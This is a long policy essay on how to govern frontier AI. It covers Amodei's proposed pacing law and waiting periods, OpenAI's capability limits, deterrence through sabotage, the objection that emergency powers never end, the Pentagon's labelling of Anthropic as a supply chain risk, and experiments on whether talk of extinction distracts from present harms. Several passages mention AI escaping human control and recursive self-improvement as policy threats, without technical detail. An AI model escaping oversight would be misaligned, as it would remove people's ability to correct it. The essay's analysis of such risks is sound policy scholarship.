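Amodei's September plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check whether it follows its stated safety practices. Companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democracies would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence later recommended similar steps. Coordination between companies is legally harder, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. This is presumably one reason Amodei wants government support for it.

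The November essay proposes five principles for a law that would bind only frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them as follows:

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as at release. They would also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
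3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators would block the training or deployment of a model above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei suggests no values.

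States could pass stricter laws, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

The fourth principle is the most novel. Amodei accepts AI as an assistant in development but wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without people. A fixed 90-day wait would limit a company to about four rounds a year in which each new model helps build the next, and a 60-day wait would limit it to about six. The wait would slow companies most when self-improvement was fastest. If one round now takes six months of work, a 90-day wait would lengthen it by at most half. If AI later cut the work to one month, the same wait would make the round four times as long.

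The waiting period has gaps, however. It does not limit how much better each new model is, and the older model can keep working in the meantime. A company might also release a series of models that are each slightly better than the last, since the rule would cover only a "much more capable" one and nobody has defined that. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says that "nothing he proposes would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating". This is a fair criticism of the waiting period but less fair to the fifth principle, because regulators could set a threshold low enough to stop progress altogether.

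Anthropic's voluntary measures are much milder than the law its chief executive wants.

| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's own practice |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model helps to build the next | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | 14 days |
| Holding back a training run | An agency could block a run if safeguards lag behind | Anthropic postponed its next run by at least six weeks |
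| Who can relax the rule | Lawmakers and the agency | Anthropic |

The voluntary 14-day delay begins when a model finishes training and keeps it out of research on future models. The voluntary six-week delay postpones the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for one model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day wait could grow over time. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that smaller research projects will continue during the training delay and that Anthropic is moving well over 100 people towards security, alignment and monitoring. Amodei says no security incident caused the delay, and he presents these measures as experiments that the company may change. Six weeks matters in a close race, but it is only about a ninth of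 one of the extra years he hopes to gain.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggest two principles for common standards. The first is that there should be limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it goes beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

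The thresholds closely resemble Amodei's fifth principle. The limit relative to people goes further, because it would apply even to a perfectly aligned AI. Altman and Brockman argue that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. A government that always follows advice it cannot check has in effect handed over its decisions, even if the adviser means well.

To set the thresholds, they favour perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Take a passage of *N* words, and let *p*₁ to *p*ₙ be the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. (In practice, models predict tokens, which are often parts of words.) Then:

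perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

If the model gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity usually falls smoothly as models improve, but it is an awkward basis for a law. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories can hardly compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity is also a strange measure for a limit defined relative to people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small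 language models predicted the next word better than people did, although those models were far worse than people at almost everything else.

OpenAI would base the first threshold mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which has become harder as models have improved. That seems a better test because it concerns control directly.

OpenAI's new proposal doesn't specify a number for any limit or who would enforce one. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had suggested a limit on the yearly growth of capability and an international inspector like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the new proposal "a high-level idea" and says its details will matter a lot. OpenAI's main reason for wanting common standards is that cautious companies fall behind in the race.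 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards.

### The case for national leadership

Others see the same stakes mainly as a question of national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for this view in *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He thought that AI could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027 and that superintelligence would soon follow, giving whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He did not trust start-ups to control such a technology or keep it from Chinese spies, and he predicted that the American government would take charge by 2027 or 2028 in a project comparable to the Manhattan Project. He also argued that a large lead would make the work safer, because a country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, could give up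 some of its lead to solve alignment problems. Private companies still build the leading models, but the idea of giving up part of a lead for safety is now central to Amodei's case.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned against a race of this kind. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that if the United States tried to build an AI that could end China's independence, or escape American control and endanger everyone, China would try to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They proposed a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

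They call their form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals can respond with espionage, then covert sabotage, then cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort, missiles. Because each state expects its own bid to fail, none makes one. To keep the arrangement stable, the three authors want states to make clear how they would escalate and to build large data centres away from cities.

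The nonproliferation part concerns terrorists and other hostile groups. States would track advanced chips much as they track the material for nuclear weapons, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and require safeguards against misuse. The competitiveness part covers a country's own strength. The United States would build drones, attract skilled immigrants, and make more chips at home so that a war over Taiwan could not cut off its supply.

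Deterrence in this form appeals to rivals because it needs no treaty or trust. But it only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Here, a state has to strike before the danger arrives, relying on its spies' reports about what researchers are doing. It may start a war over ordinary research if it strikes too early, or achieve nothing if it strikes too late. Progress in algorithms makes the timing harder to judge because it is much harder to observe than a large data centre. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted also allows sabotage or force as a last resort, but its members would at least have agreed in advance on what is forbidden.

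President Trump rejected a slowdown on the simpler ground that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Trump argues that rules should be lighter because China might close the gap, and he plays down wider worries about AI. This competitive framing does not depend on a belief that AI could cause human extinction.

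### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei's plan depends on American companies having a lead, and the size of that lead limits how long they can delay. Scher and colleagues estimated it at about six months. If American companies are 12 months away from some critical level of ability and Chinese companies are 18 months away, the Americans can delay by at most six months without China getting there first, whether they pause once or slow down gradually.

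Export controls could allow a longer delay. If they cut Chinese progress to 80 percent of its current speed, China would need 22.5 months, and the Americans could delay by 10.5 months. At half speed, China would need 36 months, and the Americans could delay by 24. On these figures, Amodei's extra year or two would require controls to slow China by a quarter to a half. They would not need to slow China as much if the American lead is larger than Amodei assumes, as Mowshowitz thinks it is.

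Amodei wants to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off its remote access to data centres and protect American models from theft. Anthropic takes a similar position in a paper on the United States and China in 2028, arguing that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. But in Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) complained that Chinese laboratories stay "right on our heels" through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Distillation makes export controls less effective, but it also strengthens the case for pacing, because a laboratory that learns partly by copying American models would slow somewhat if the Americans slowed down.

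The controls create a diplomatic problem too. Amodei wants China's cooperation on safety while trying to hold back its AI industry. Romero quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to "curb China's AI development". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had already made a similar criticism of the alliance of democracies he proposed in June. Fist, Khan and colleagues reply in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations. They may be right, but a government that has just lost access to chips has less reason to believe that its rival is motivated by safety.

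The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that dangers on the scale Amodei describes require a wider institution. It recommends a United Nations process on verification and a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems, whose legitimacy would extend beyond one coalition. The proposal fits the claim that AI threatens everyone, but it does not explain why either great power would obey such a body, and the process would probably take longer than a lead of six months or a year. The United States has already taken steps towards a smaller arrangement, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it would not slow anyone down.

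Coordination looks easier among the democracies. Most of the frontier companies are American, so a federal law could bind them. Voluntary promises are weaker. When Anthropic made an earlier call for a pause, Scientific American quoted a sceptic who said that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk has since responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but that doesn't commit him to slowing down. A coalition of democracies could probably slow the frontier for a while without China, but it could not keep doing so after China had caught up unless its members were prepared to fall behind.

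### When survival becomes a reason to hurry

Describing AI as a matter of survival can make people more careful, but it can make them less careful if they think survival depends on winning. Suppose a government chooses between a careful programme and a hurried one. The careful programme has a 50 percent chance of getting to superintelligence first and, if it does, a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. For the hurried programme, those chances are 80 percent and 20 percent. Assume for simplicity that the rival would build safely. Catastrophe is worth 0, a safe victory 1, and a victory by the rival *v*.

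- The careful programme is worth 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5*v*, or 0.49 + 0.5*v*.
- The hurried programme is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2*v*, or 0.64 + 0.2*v*.

If the government thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as good as its own, with *v* at 0.8, care is worth 0.89 and haste 0.80. If it thinks defeat would be no better than extinction, *v* is 0 and haste is worth more, at 0.64 to 0.49. When *v* is below 0.5, the government hurries, and the chance that it causes a catastrophe rises from 1 percent to 16 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the danger comes from how bad a government thinks losing would be, even when it understands the technical risk perfectly.

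*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* raises this worry about Amodei himself. In his January essay, he described how AI could support a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship and cited China's surveillance state as a reason for Anthropic to help the United States. If a Chinese victory would mean permanent tyranny, then *v* is close to zero and the argument for speed becomes very strong. This reasoning also works in practice, at least as a political argument, since Trump uses the race with China to argue for lighter rules and against safety requirements.

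A developer far enough ahead can slow down and still finish first, so competition does not always defeat caution. In the example, a government with a 90 percent chance of winning if it proceeded carefully would gain nothing by rushing. This supports Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's argument, but the other side can make the same calculation, which weakens the argument. As one country's lead grows, its rival has more reason to steal, cut corners or, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect, attack. National leadership is safest when the leader can persuade its rival that losing the race would be tolerable, and talk of dominance makes that much harder.

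### The reply to critics who want more

Many of the sharpest critics of pacing share Amodei's fears. In Common Dreams, Bernie Sanders compares the situation to a car racing towards a cliff, whose driver should brake rather than ease off the accelerator. His bill with Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in force. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that regulators cannot approve models one by one because nobody knows how to reliably tell which future models will be dangerous. Unsafe companies might then pass official tests and gain a stamp of approval.

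Amodei replies that a halt in one country would hand the lead to authoritarian states. This is a reasonable answer to a national ban like the one in the bill, but not to a verified worldwide halt. He has to rely on two other arguments against that proposal, that AI will bring large benefits and that companies can build it safely, and he has argued for the first more fully than the second.

He can also point out that his law would include the power to stop, since his second and fifth principles would let regulators block a training run before it began. A ban makes dangerous development illegal until somebody proves it safe, while his proposal keeps it legal until a company reaches a threshold and must show that its safeguards have kept up. If the agency set that threshold just above today's models and accepted only strong evidence, the two policies would be much the same for a while. But Westover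 and Sheffield's objection would still apply, because the agency cannot know where to set the threshold if it has no way to measure danger.

Fist and colleagues, by contrast, are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, particularly if regulators do it badly. They would prepare now by building the government's expertise and ways to verify agreements, and would set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. If research crossed a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to work that makes automation safer. This approach would sacrifice little if the danger turned out to be small, but it would delay the decision to slow down, which might leave less time to make it.

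Another doubt is whether Anthropic will fight for the law its chief executive describes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the head of a leading company set the pace at all. Charlie Bullock of the research organization LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but, as Common Dreams reports, says the one federal bill the company has backed would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has promised to make the five principles one of his top priorities. As a test, Bullock suggests that someone write them into a strong federal bill and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

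## The objection that the framing licenses emergency rule

Each of the policies described so far would give someone a new power. The draft treaty would let inspectors enter data centres and interview researchers, Amodei's law would let regulators stop a training run, and the deterrence strategy would have states sabotage each other's projects. Critics of emergency power doubt that the people who hold such powers would ever have to give them up, even if the measures begin with good intentions.

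Their argument runs as follows:

1. If the survival of humanity is at stake, any cost of preventing its loss is acceptable.
2. The threat has no clear end, because somebody could always build a dangerous AI later.
3. Only a few experts can judge the size of the threat, so legislators, courts and voters cannot tell when it has shrunk.
4. The authorities can therefore justify each new power, and they never reach a point at which they must give one back.

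The objection applies even if AI is dangerous and nobody lies about it. Honest officials facing a real danger would still end up with emergency rule, since none of them would want to be the one who relaxed the rules too early.

Officials would learn little about whether the threat is real from years without a catastrophe. Suppose they see a 50 percent chance that it is real, and think a real threat would have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year while the emergency powers are in force. After ten years without one, they should still put the chance that the threat is real at 49.75 percent. Supporters will say that the powers worked, opponents will say that there was never anything to prevent, and the absence of a catastrophe will fit both accounts almost equally well.

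Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. An essay in New Humanist, a British magazine, cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert saw a 5 percent chance that superintelligence, if anyone achieves it, would kill or permanently disempower humanity within a century. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the risk below that of an asteroid strike, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. If a government picks its advisers from one end of this range, that choice largely determines whether it will conclude that it faces an emergency.

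Critics can object even to a view that limits what may be sacrificed to prevent extinction. Extinction would be such a large loss that even a small chance of it would let officials defend a wide range of measures, as long as each did less harm than the expected loss. The claim that any sacrifice is acceptable is the easiest to attack, but few people who fear AI believe it. Shulman and Thornley, for example, put an upper limit on what prevention is worth.

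### When the remedy does the damage

Response risk is the risk that measures taken against a catastrophe themselves cause grave harm. For example, if governments sprayed reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, and a nuclear war then destroyed the spraying system, temperatures would rise abruptly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change includes response risk in its assessments, but Cremer and Kemp (2024) complain in *Democratising Risk* that scholars of existential risk mostly leave it out.

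They blame what they call the techno-utopian approach, which shaped the field from the start and which they trace mainly to Bostrom. It defines an existential catastrophe by the future value that would be lost, and counts never reaching a very high level of technology as such a loss. By this definition, a fair and sustainable world that lasted a billion years without much new technology would be a catastrophe, like extinction. A wider definition lets a government declare more emergencies.

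Cremer and Kemp are especially worried about a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a disaster to reassert their authority and hide their decisions from the public. They argue that emergency powers rest on a mistaken picture of how people behave. Research on disasters has found that mass panic is a myth but that elites do panic and exploit crises.

The critics' main example is nuclear weapons. The United States gave the president sole authority to launch them and built a system of secrecy that, in the critics' view, weakened democratic control and may have done little to stop the weapons from spreading. The critics borrow the term "thermonuclear monarchy" from the scholar Elaine Scarry. The history is more complicated than this suggests, because President Truman reserved the decision for himself partly to keep it away from the generals. The example is still useful to the critics, since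 the president has kept this authority long after the Cold War ended.

Cremer and Kemp call worldwide surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", which overstates his position, because he declines in the paper to say whether the case for it outweighs the case against. But another of their objections does not depend on his intentions. The armies, powerful states and large technology companies that would run the surveillance are also the most likely to build dangerous technologies, and watching ordinary citizens would do little to restrain them.

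Cremer and Kemp still think bans and moratoria deserve a more serious hearing, and they criticize the field for assuming that nobody can stop a technology. Their concern is who decides on such measures and how governments enforce them. They want ordinary citizens to judge the proposals because the future belongs to everyone, diverse groups reason better than small groups of experts, and voters are unlikely to accept a measure that might kill them.

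The argument about voters is stronger for measures that endanger people's lives than for those that endanger their liberties. The Patriot Act, which widened the American government's powers of surveillance and detention, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and only one senator voted against it. Frightened voters and their representatives may well approve emergency powers, especially if they expect the powers to be used against other people.

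### A danger that nobody can declare over

Most emergencies end when their cause does, as when a flood recedes or an enemy surrenders. Hobson and Corry argue that existential risk has no such ending, because a risk, unlike a direct threat, is only a set of conditions that make some future harm possible, and such conditions always exist. If a government uses exceptional powers against risks that it once reserved for threats, it can act against anything that might one day contribute to a disaster. They call this a politics of "total risk-security".

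Ord's goal of lasting existential security has a similar problem. He wants humanity to reach safety first and then reflect at length on what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot know whether they are safe until they have decided what would count as losing their potential. Nearly everyone would count extinction, but people who disagree about whether an outcome such as permanent stagnation is a catastrophe will also disagree about when the emergency is over.

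Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use the same distinction but prefer the language of risk, because they think it makes long-term cooperation easier. They concede that it can create a permanent, diffuse sense of insecurity and lead people to police themselves. If both accounts are right, threat language tends to justify harsher powers, while risk language tends to justify longer-lasting ones. For example, a rule that makes companies wait 90 days between models is far less severe than martial law, but a government could keep it for as long as AI improves.

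### What twenty-five American texts can show

The critics' argument predicts that talk of catastrophe will go together with exceptional powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did not set out to test this, but their study offers some evidence. They drew some of their codes from securitization theory and added others after a first round of analysis. The table gives some of their counts of how often two codes appeared together:

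| | With "regulation" | With "control" | With "militarization" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk" | 66 | 106 | 27 |
| "Threat" | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| "Catastrophic" | 19 | 41 | 0 |
| "Adversary" | 1 | 13 | 18 |

In these texts, military language appeared alongside mentions of rivals but never alongside mentions of catastrophe. In three statements, for example, an international group of AI scientists warned of catastrophic risks to humanity but did not call for extraordinary measures. This counts against a simple version of the objection, in which fear of extinction leads directly to militarized rule. The figures for "control" are harder to interpret, because the word could refer to a state controlling its developers or to people keeping control of an AI.

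Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also suggest what drives each kind of language. They attribute threat language to rivalry between great powers and to defence institutions that put national security first, and risk language to civil administrators, who turn unusual worries into routine tasks and already have rules that can accommodate AI. In their account, scientists do most to present AI as a danger to humanity as a whole, using their expertise to get governments' attention. The party in power may matter too, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term, but the study had too few documents to tell.

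Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells infer that security language makes radical policies more acceptable. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Here, security language supported building AI faster. They think a government could eventually go as far as mass surveillance, but this is a conjecture based on securitization theory and Bostrom's scenario, and their counts do not measure it.

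Discourse analysis can show which words appear together and in whose documents, but not whether the words caused a law or whether an audience believed them. A defence commission will write about adversaries and also ask for military powers, and both may follow from its mandate. Testing for an effect would require comparing what governments did after different kinds of warning, preferably in several countries. The study's researchers work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which also funded it. That gives them an interest in people taking these dangers seriously, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the drawbacks of security language.

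### Who speaks for humanity?

Nobody has been elected to speak for humanity, whereas a president who claims emergency powers for the nation at least has an electorate. Ord writes that if "we" steer humanity to safety, "we" will have time to think, and Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" is. They note that most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area and that much of its money comes from billionaires and millionaires.

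Hobson and Corry add that people who spoke for humanity or civilization in the past often excluded some human beings, calling them savages. They fear that a "global security elite" would work within today's hierarchies and present the dominant powers' interests as those of the species.

The governance of AI is already very uneven. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, cites the United Nations' advisory body on AI, which counted the countries taking part in a selection of the most prominent international initiatives. The seven wealthy countries of the G7, with about a tenth of the world's people, had joined all of them, while more than a hundred other countries, over half of the UN's 193 members, had joined none.

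Membership is only a rough measure of influence, since a government can sign a declaration without having shaped it. Countries outside the initiatives may also have other priorities. *Silicon Sovereigns* observes that many people in developing countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its misuse. They might accept that AI is dangerous and still object to a cap on training if it delayed better medicine or schooling. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would give the decisions to a council that begins with only the United States and China, which together have about a fifth of the world's population.

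An earlier generation had similar hopes for aircraft. *Silicon Sovereigns*, drawing on the historian Waqar Zaidi, describes plans from the first half of the twentieth century to take air power away from governments and use an international air force to keep the peace. In practice, many of these forces would have been the armed services of particular countries, often the planner's own, flying under an international flag. Some plans borrowed empires' methods of governing distant territories. The great powers never created such a force.

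An unrepresentative group can still be right about a danger, and almost nobody wants to die. Representation matters more when choosing a response, because people who face the same danger may disagree about how much growth, privacy or independence to give up to reduce it.

### The fear of a world state

Mueller (2025) makes a libertarian version of the objection in *Rethinking AI Governance*, arguing that proposals to govern AI often can't work or would involve "extraordinary centralizations of power that could backfire on their proponents". He complains that they let "the tail of AI applications wag the dog" of the whole digital economy. Under the draft treaty, for example, owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a monitored facility, whatever they used it for.

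Mueller also calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in the subtitle of his *Journal of Cyber Policy* article, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). If he is right, emergency powers would bring all the dangers of concentrated authority without preventing anything. But the argument about powers that never shrink is harder to refute, because unlike this one it does not depend on a technical judgement about AI.

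The investor Peter Thiel gives the objection a religious form. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he listed a totalitarian one-world state among the existential risks, next to nuclear war and AI, and said that people who fear the other risks usually propose world government as the solution. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power over the world before its end. Thiel suggested that such a figure would take power today by talking constantly about Armageddon, and he connected this with a biblical warning about people who promise "peace and safety".

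The theology adds no evidence about what an AI treaty would do. Thiel's political point can stand without it, because people could not flee a tyrannical world state as they can a tyrannical country. But his reasoning closely resembles the reasoning he attacks. He argues that a disaster that may be unlikely should weigh heavily in today's decisions because it would be permanent. Critics who reject that step when the disaster is extinction should be careful about accepting it here. An AI treaty also falls far short of a world government, particularly if, like MIRI's draft, it lets countries leave after a year's notice.

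*New Humanist* points out that Thiel, who was among the first to warn that fear might lead to too much regulation, has invested in AI companies including Palantir and OpenAI. Palantir, which he co-founded, sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies. It would probably profit from a government that wanted to watch everyone, though this does not refute his warning.

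### A security label for an AI company

A dispute between Anthropic and the United States Department of Defense shows how a government can use security language against a company. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) traces the dispute to February 2026, when President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government designated the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might make military systems unsafe or unreliable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to back down over his concern that the military could use Claude, the company's AI model, for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones.

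Anthropic challenged the government in two courts under different rules and got different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing them. She saw no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

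In the other case, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by contract. As evidence, it cited the company's own statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns what a company does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News reports that in her view, a supplier that is open about its limits and enforces them honestly is not the kind of danger the law covers.

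The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in their work for the military. Other federal agencies can still use it. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering further review.

The case is only a partial test of the objection. The government cited national security, not the survival of humanity, and any army has an ordinary interest in software that won't refuse a task mid-operation. Even so, the ruling gives the critics good reason to worry. The majority accepted a reasonable fear of what the company might do, without requiring that it had sabotaged anything, and counted the company's safety restrictions against it. If a government regards limits on surveillance as a security problem, putting it in charge of frontier AI may not protect people from surveillance. But the department was still subject to the law. The company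 could sue, and it won one of its two cases, although the other court deferred to the department's security arguments.

### Law, treaties and private power

Naming a threat does not by itself suspend any law. Sanders's speech about an emergency gave nobody new powers. Von der Leyen read the warning about extinction to the European Parliament, and the European Union then passed its AI Act through the ordinary procedure. *New Humanist* praises the Act for its democratic approval, clear rules, right to complain and focus on high-risk uses. It criticizes the Act for requiring only periodic reviews instead of firm sunset clauses, under which powers end on a set date unless lawmakers renew them.

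The British and American governments set up their AI safety institutes without a vote of Parliament or Congress, but the institutes could only make recommendations. Ordinary lawmaking is therefore a good answer to the fear that leaders will ignore the law. It is a weaker answer to the fear that powers will never shrink, because most ordinary laws have no end date either.

Treaties can also take powers away from states. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention banned hostile uses of weather modification, and Cremer and Kemp think it curtailed further research. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of biological weapons, which states gave up for their own security before negotiating a worldwide ban.

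Neither treaty led to a world police force, but neither has an inspectorate. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing the ban. A treaty on superintelligence with equally weak checks would endanger few liberties, but it might not stop anyone. Stronger checks would make cheating harder but give inspectors more power, so the critics would want to know who controls the inspectors.

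Inaction would not keep power dispersed. *Silicon Sovereigns* reports that by 2022, companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. It compares the largest technology companies with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of world trade and had its own army. Scher and colleagues fear that without an agreement, one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Critics of emergency power therefore have to compare a state holding new powers with a future in which a few companies may hold them.

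A company cannot yet imprison or conscript anyone, though, and governments can still regulate it or break it up. Governments also buy AI from these companies, so giving the state more power over them could leave both stronger. In the Pentagon dispute, a private company tried to limit surveillance, and a state with full control of the company's models could have removed those limits.

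## The objection that it serves AI companies and hides present harms

Critics of the AI industry also fear concentrated power, but they see it growing more in companies than in governments. Many of the best-known warnings about extinction come from people who are building the technology, and these critics ask what the builders gain by issuing them. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that fear of superintelligence diverts money and political attention from harms that are already happening. In his view, it also lets dominant firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety, which protects them from antitrust and privacy law, and it leads the public to tolerate present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

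The objection is easier to test as three separate claims:

- Distraction: talk of catastrophe draws attention and money away from harms that AI already causes.
- Capture: rules written to prevent a catastrophe suit the firms that can afford to follow them.
- Authority: the framing turns the people who build AI into experts whom governments cannot do without.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, voters might keep worrying about surveillance while Congress passed a safety law that only a few companies could afford to obey. The claims also don't depend on how close superintelligence is, which helps El Louadi. He wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in AI, but less than a year later Amodei was calling for a slowdown because AI systems were helping to build their successors, though still under human direction.

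### Harms that need no superintelligence

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan's essay in the magazine Noema, describes Amazon warehouses where handheld devices choose workers' routes, monitor bathroom breaks and automatically fire those who fall behind. It also describes content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who look at child abuse and violence all day so that AI systems can learn to filter it out. Legislators could address both problems with ordinary labour law. O'Sullivan thinks the prospect of superintelligence makes such reforms look trivial, because there seems little point in improving a workplace if all work is about to disappear.

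AlgorithmWatch, a European organization that investigates automated decision-making, published Müller and Spielkamp's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* in 2025. They object to multiplying a 1 percent chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future lives and letting the result outweigh anything that affects only people alive today. This method has no place for a right that nobody may trade away, such as a right to equal treatment, even though it looks neutral because nearly everyone opposes extinction.

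The criticism is weaker against Shulman and Thornley, who count only living people, though they too add up lives without considering rights.

Müller and Spielkamp take long-term dangers seriously and suggest one that they think longtermists neglect. Human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a later threat to everyone. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), from the other side of the debate, makes the closely related argument that present harms from AI may make other existential risks worse. Someone who accepted this argument and feared catastrophe would have a reason to fight surveillance and misinformation. The two agendas are therefore compatible in principle but can still compete for attention and money.

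### Three experiments on public concern

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk really lowers people's concern about the present. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance:

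- Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants.
- Study 2, in May 2024, had 1,500 American and 1,500 British participants.
- Study 3, in June 2024, had 4,800 American participants.

Nobody took part more than once, and the researchers balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. They randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, another read about immediate harms, and a third read about benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

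Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed some of these ratings. The adjusted *P* value is corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
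|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
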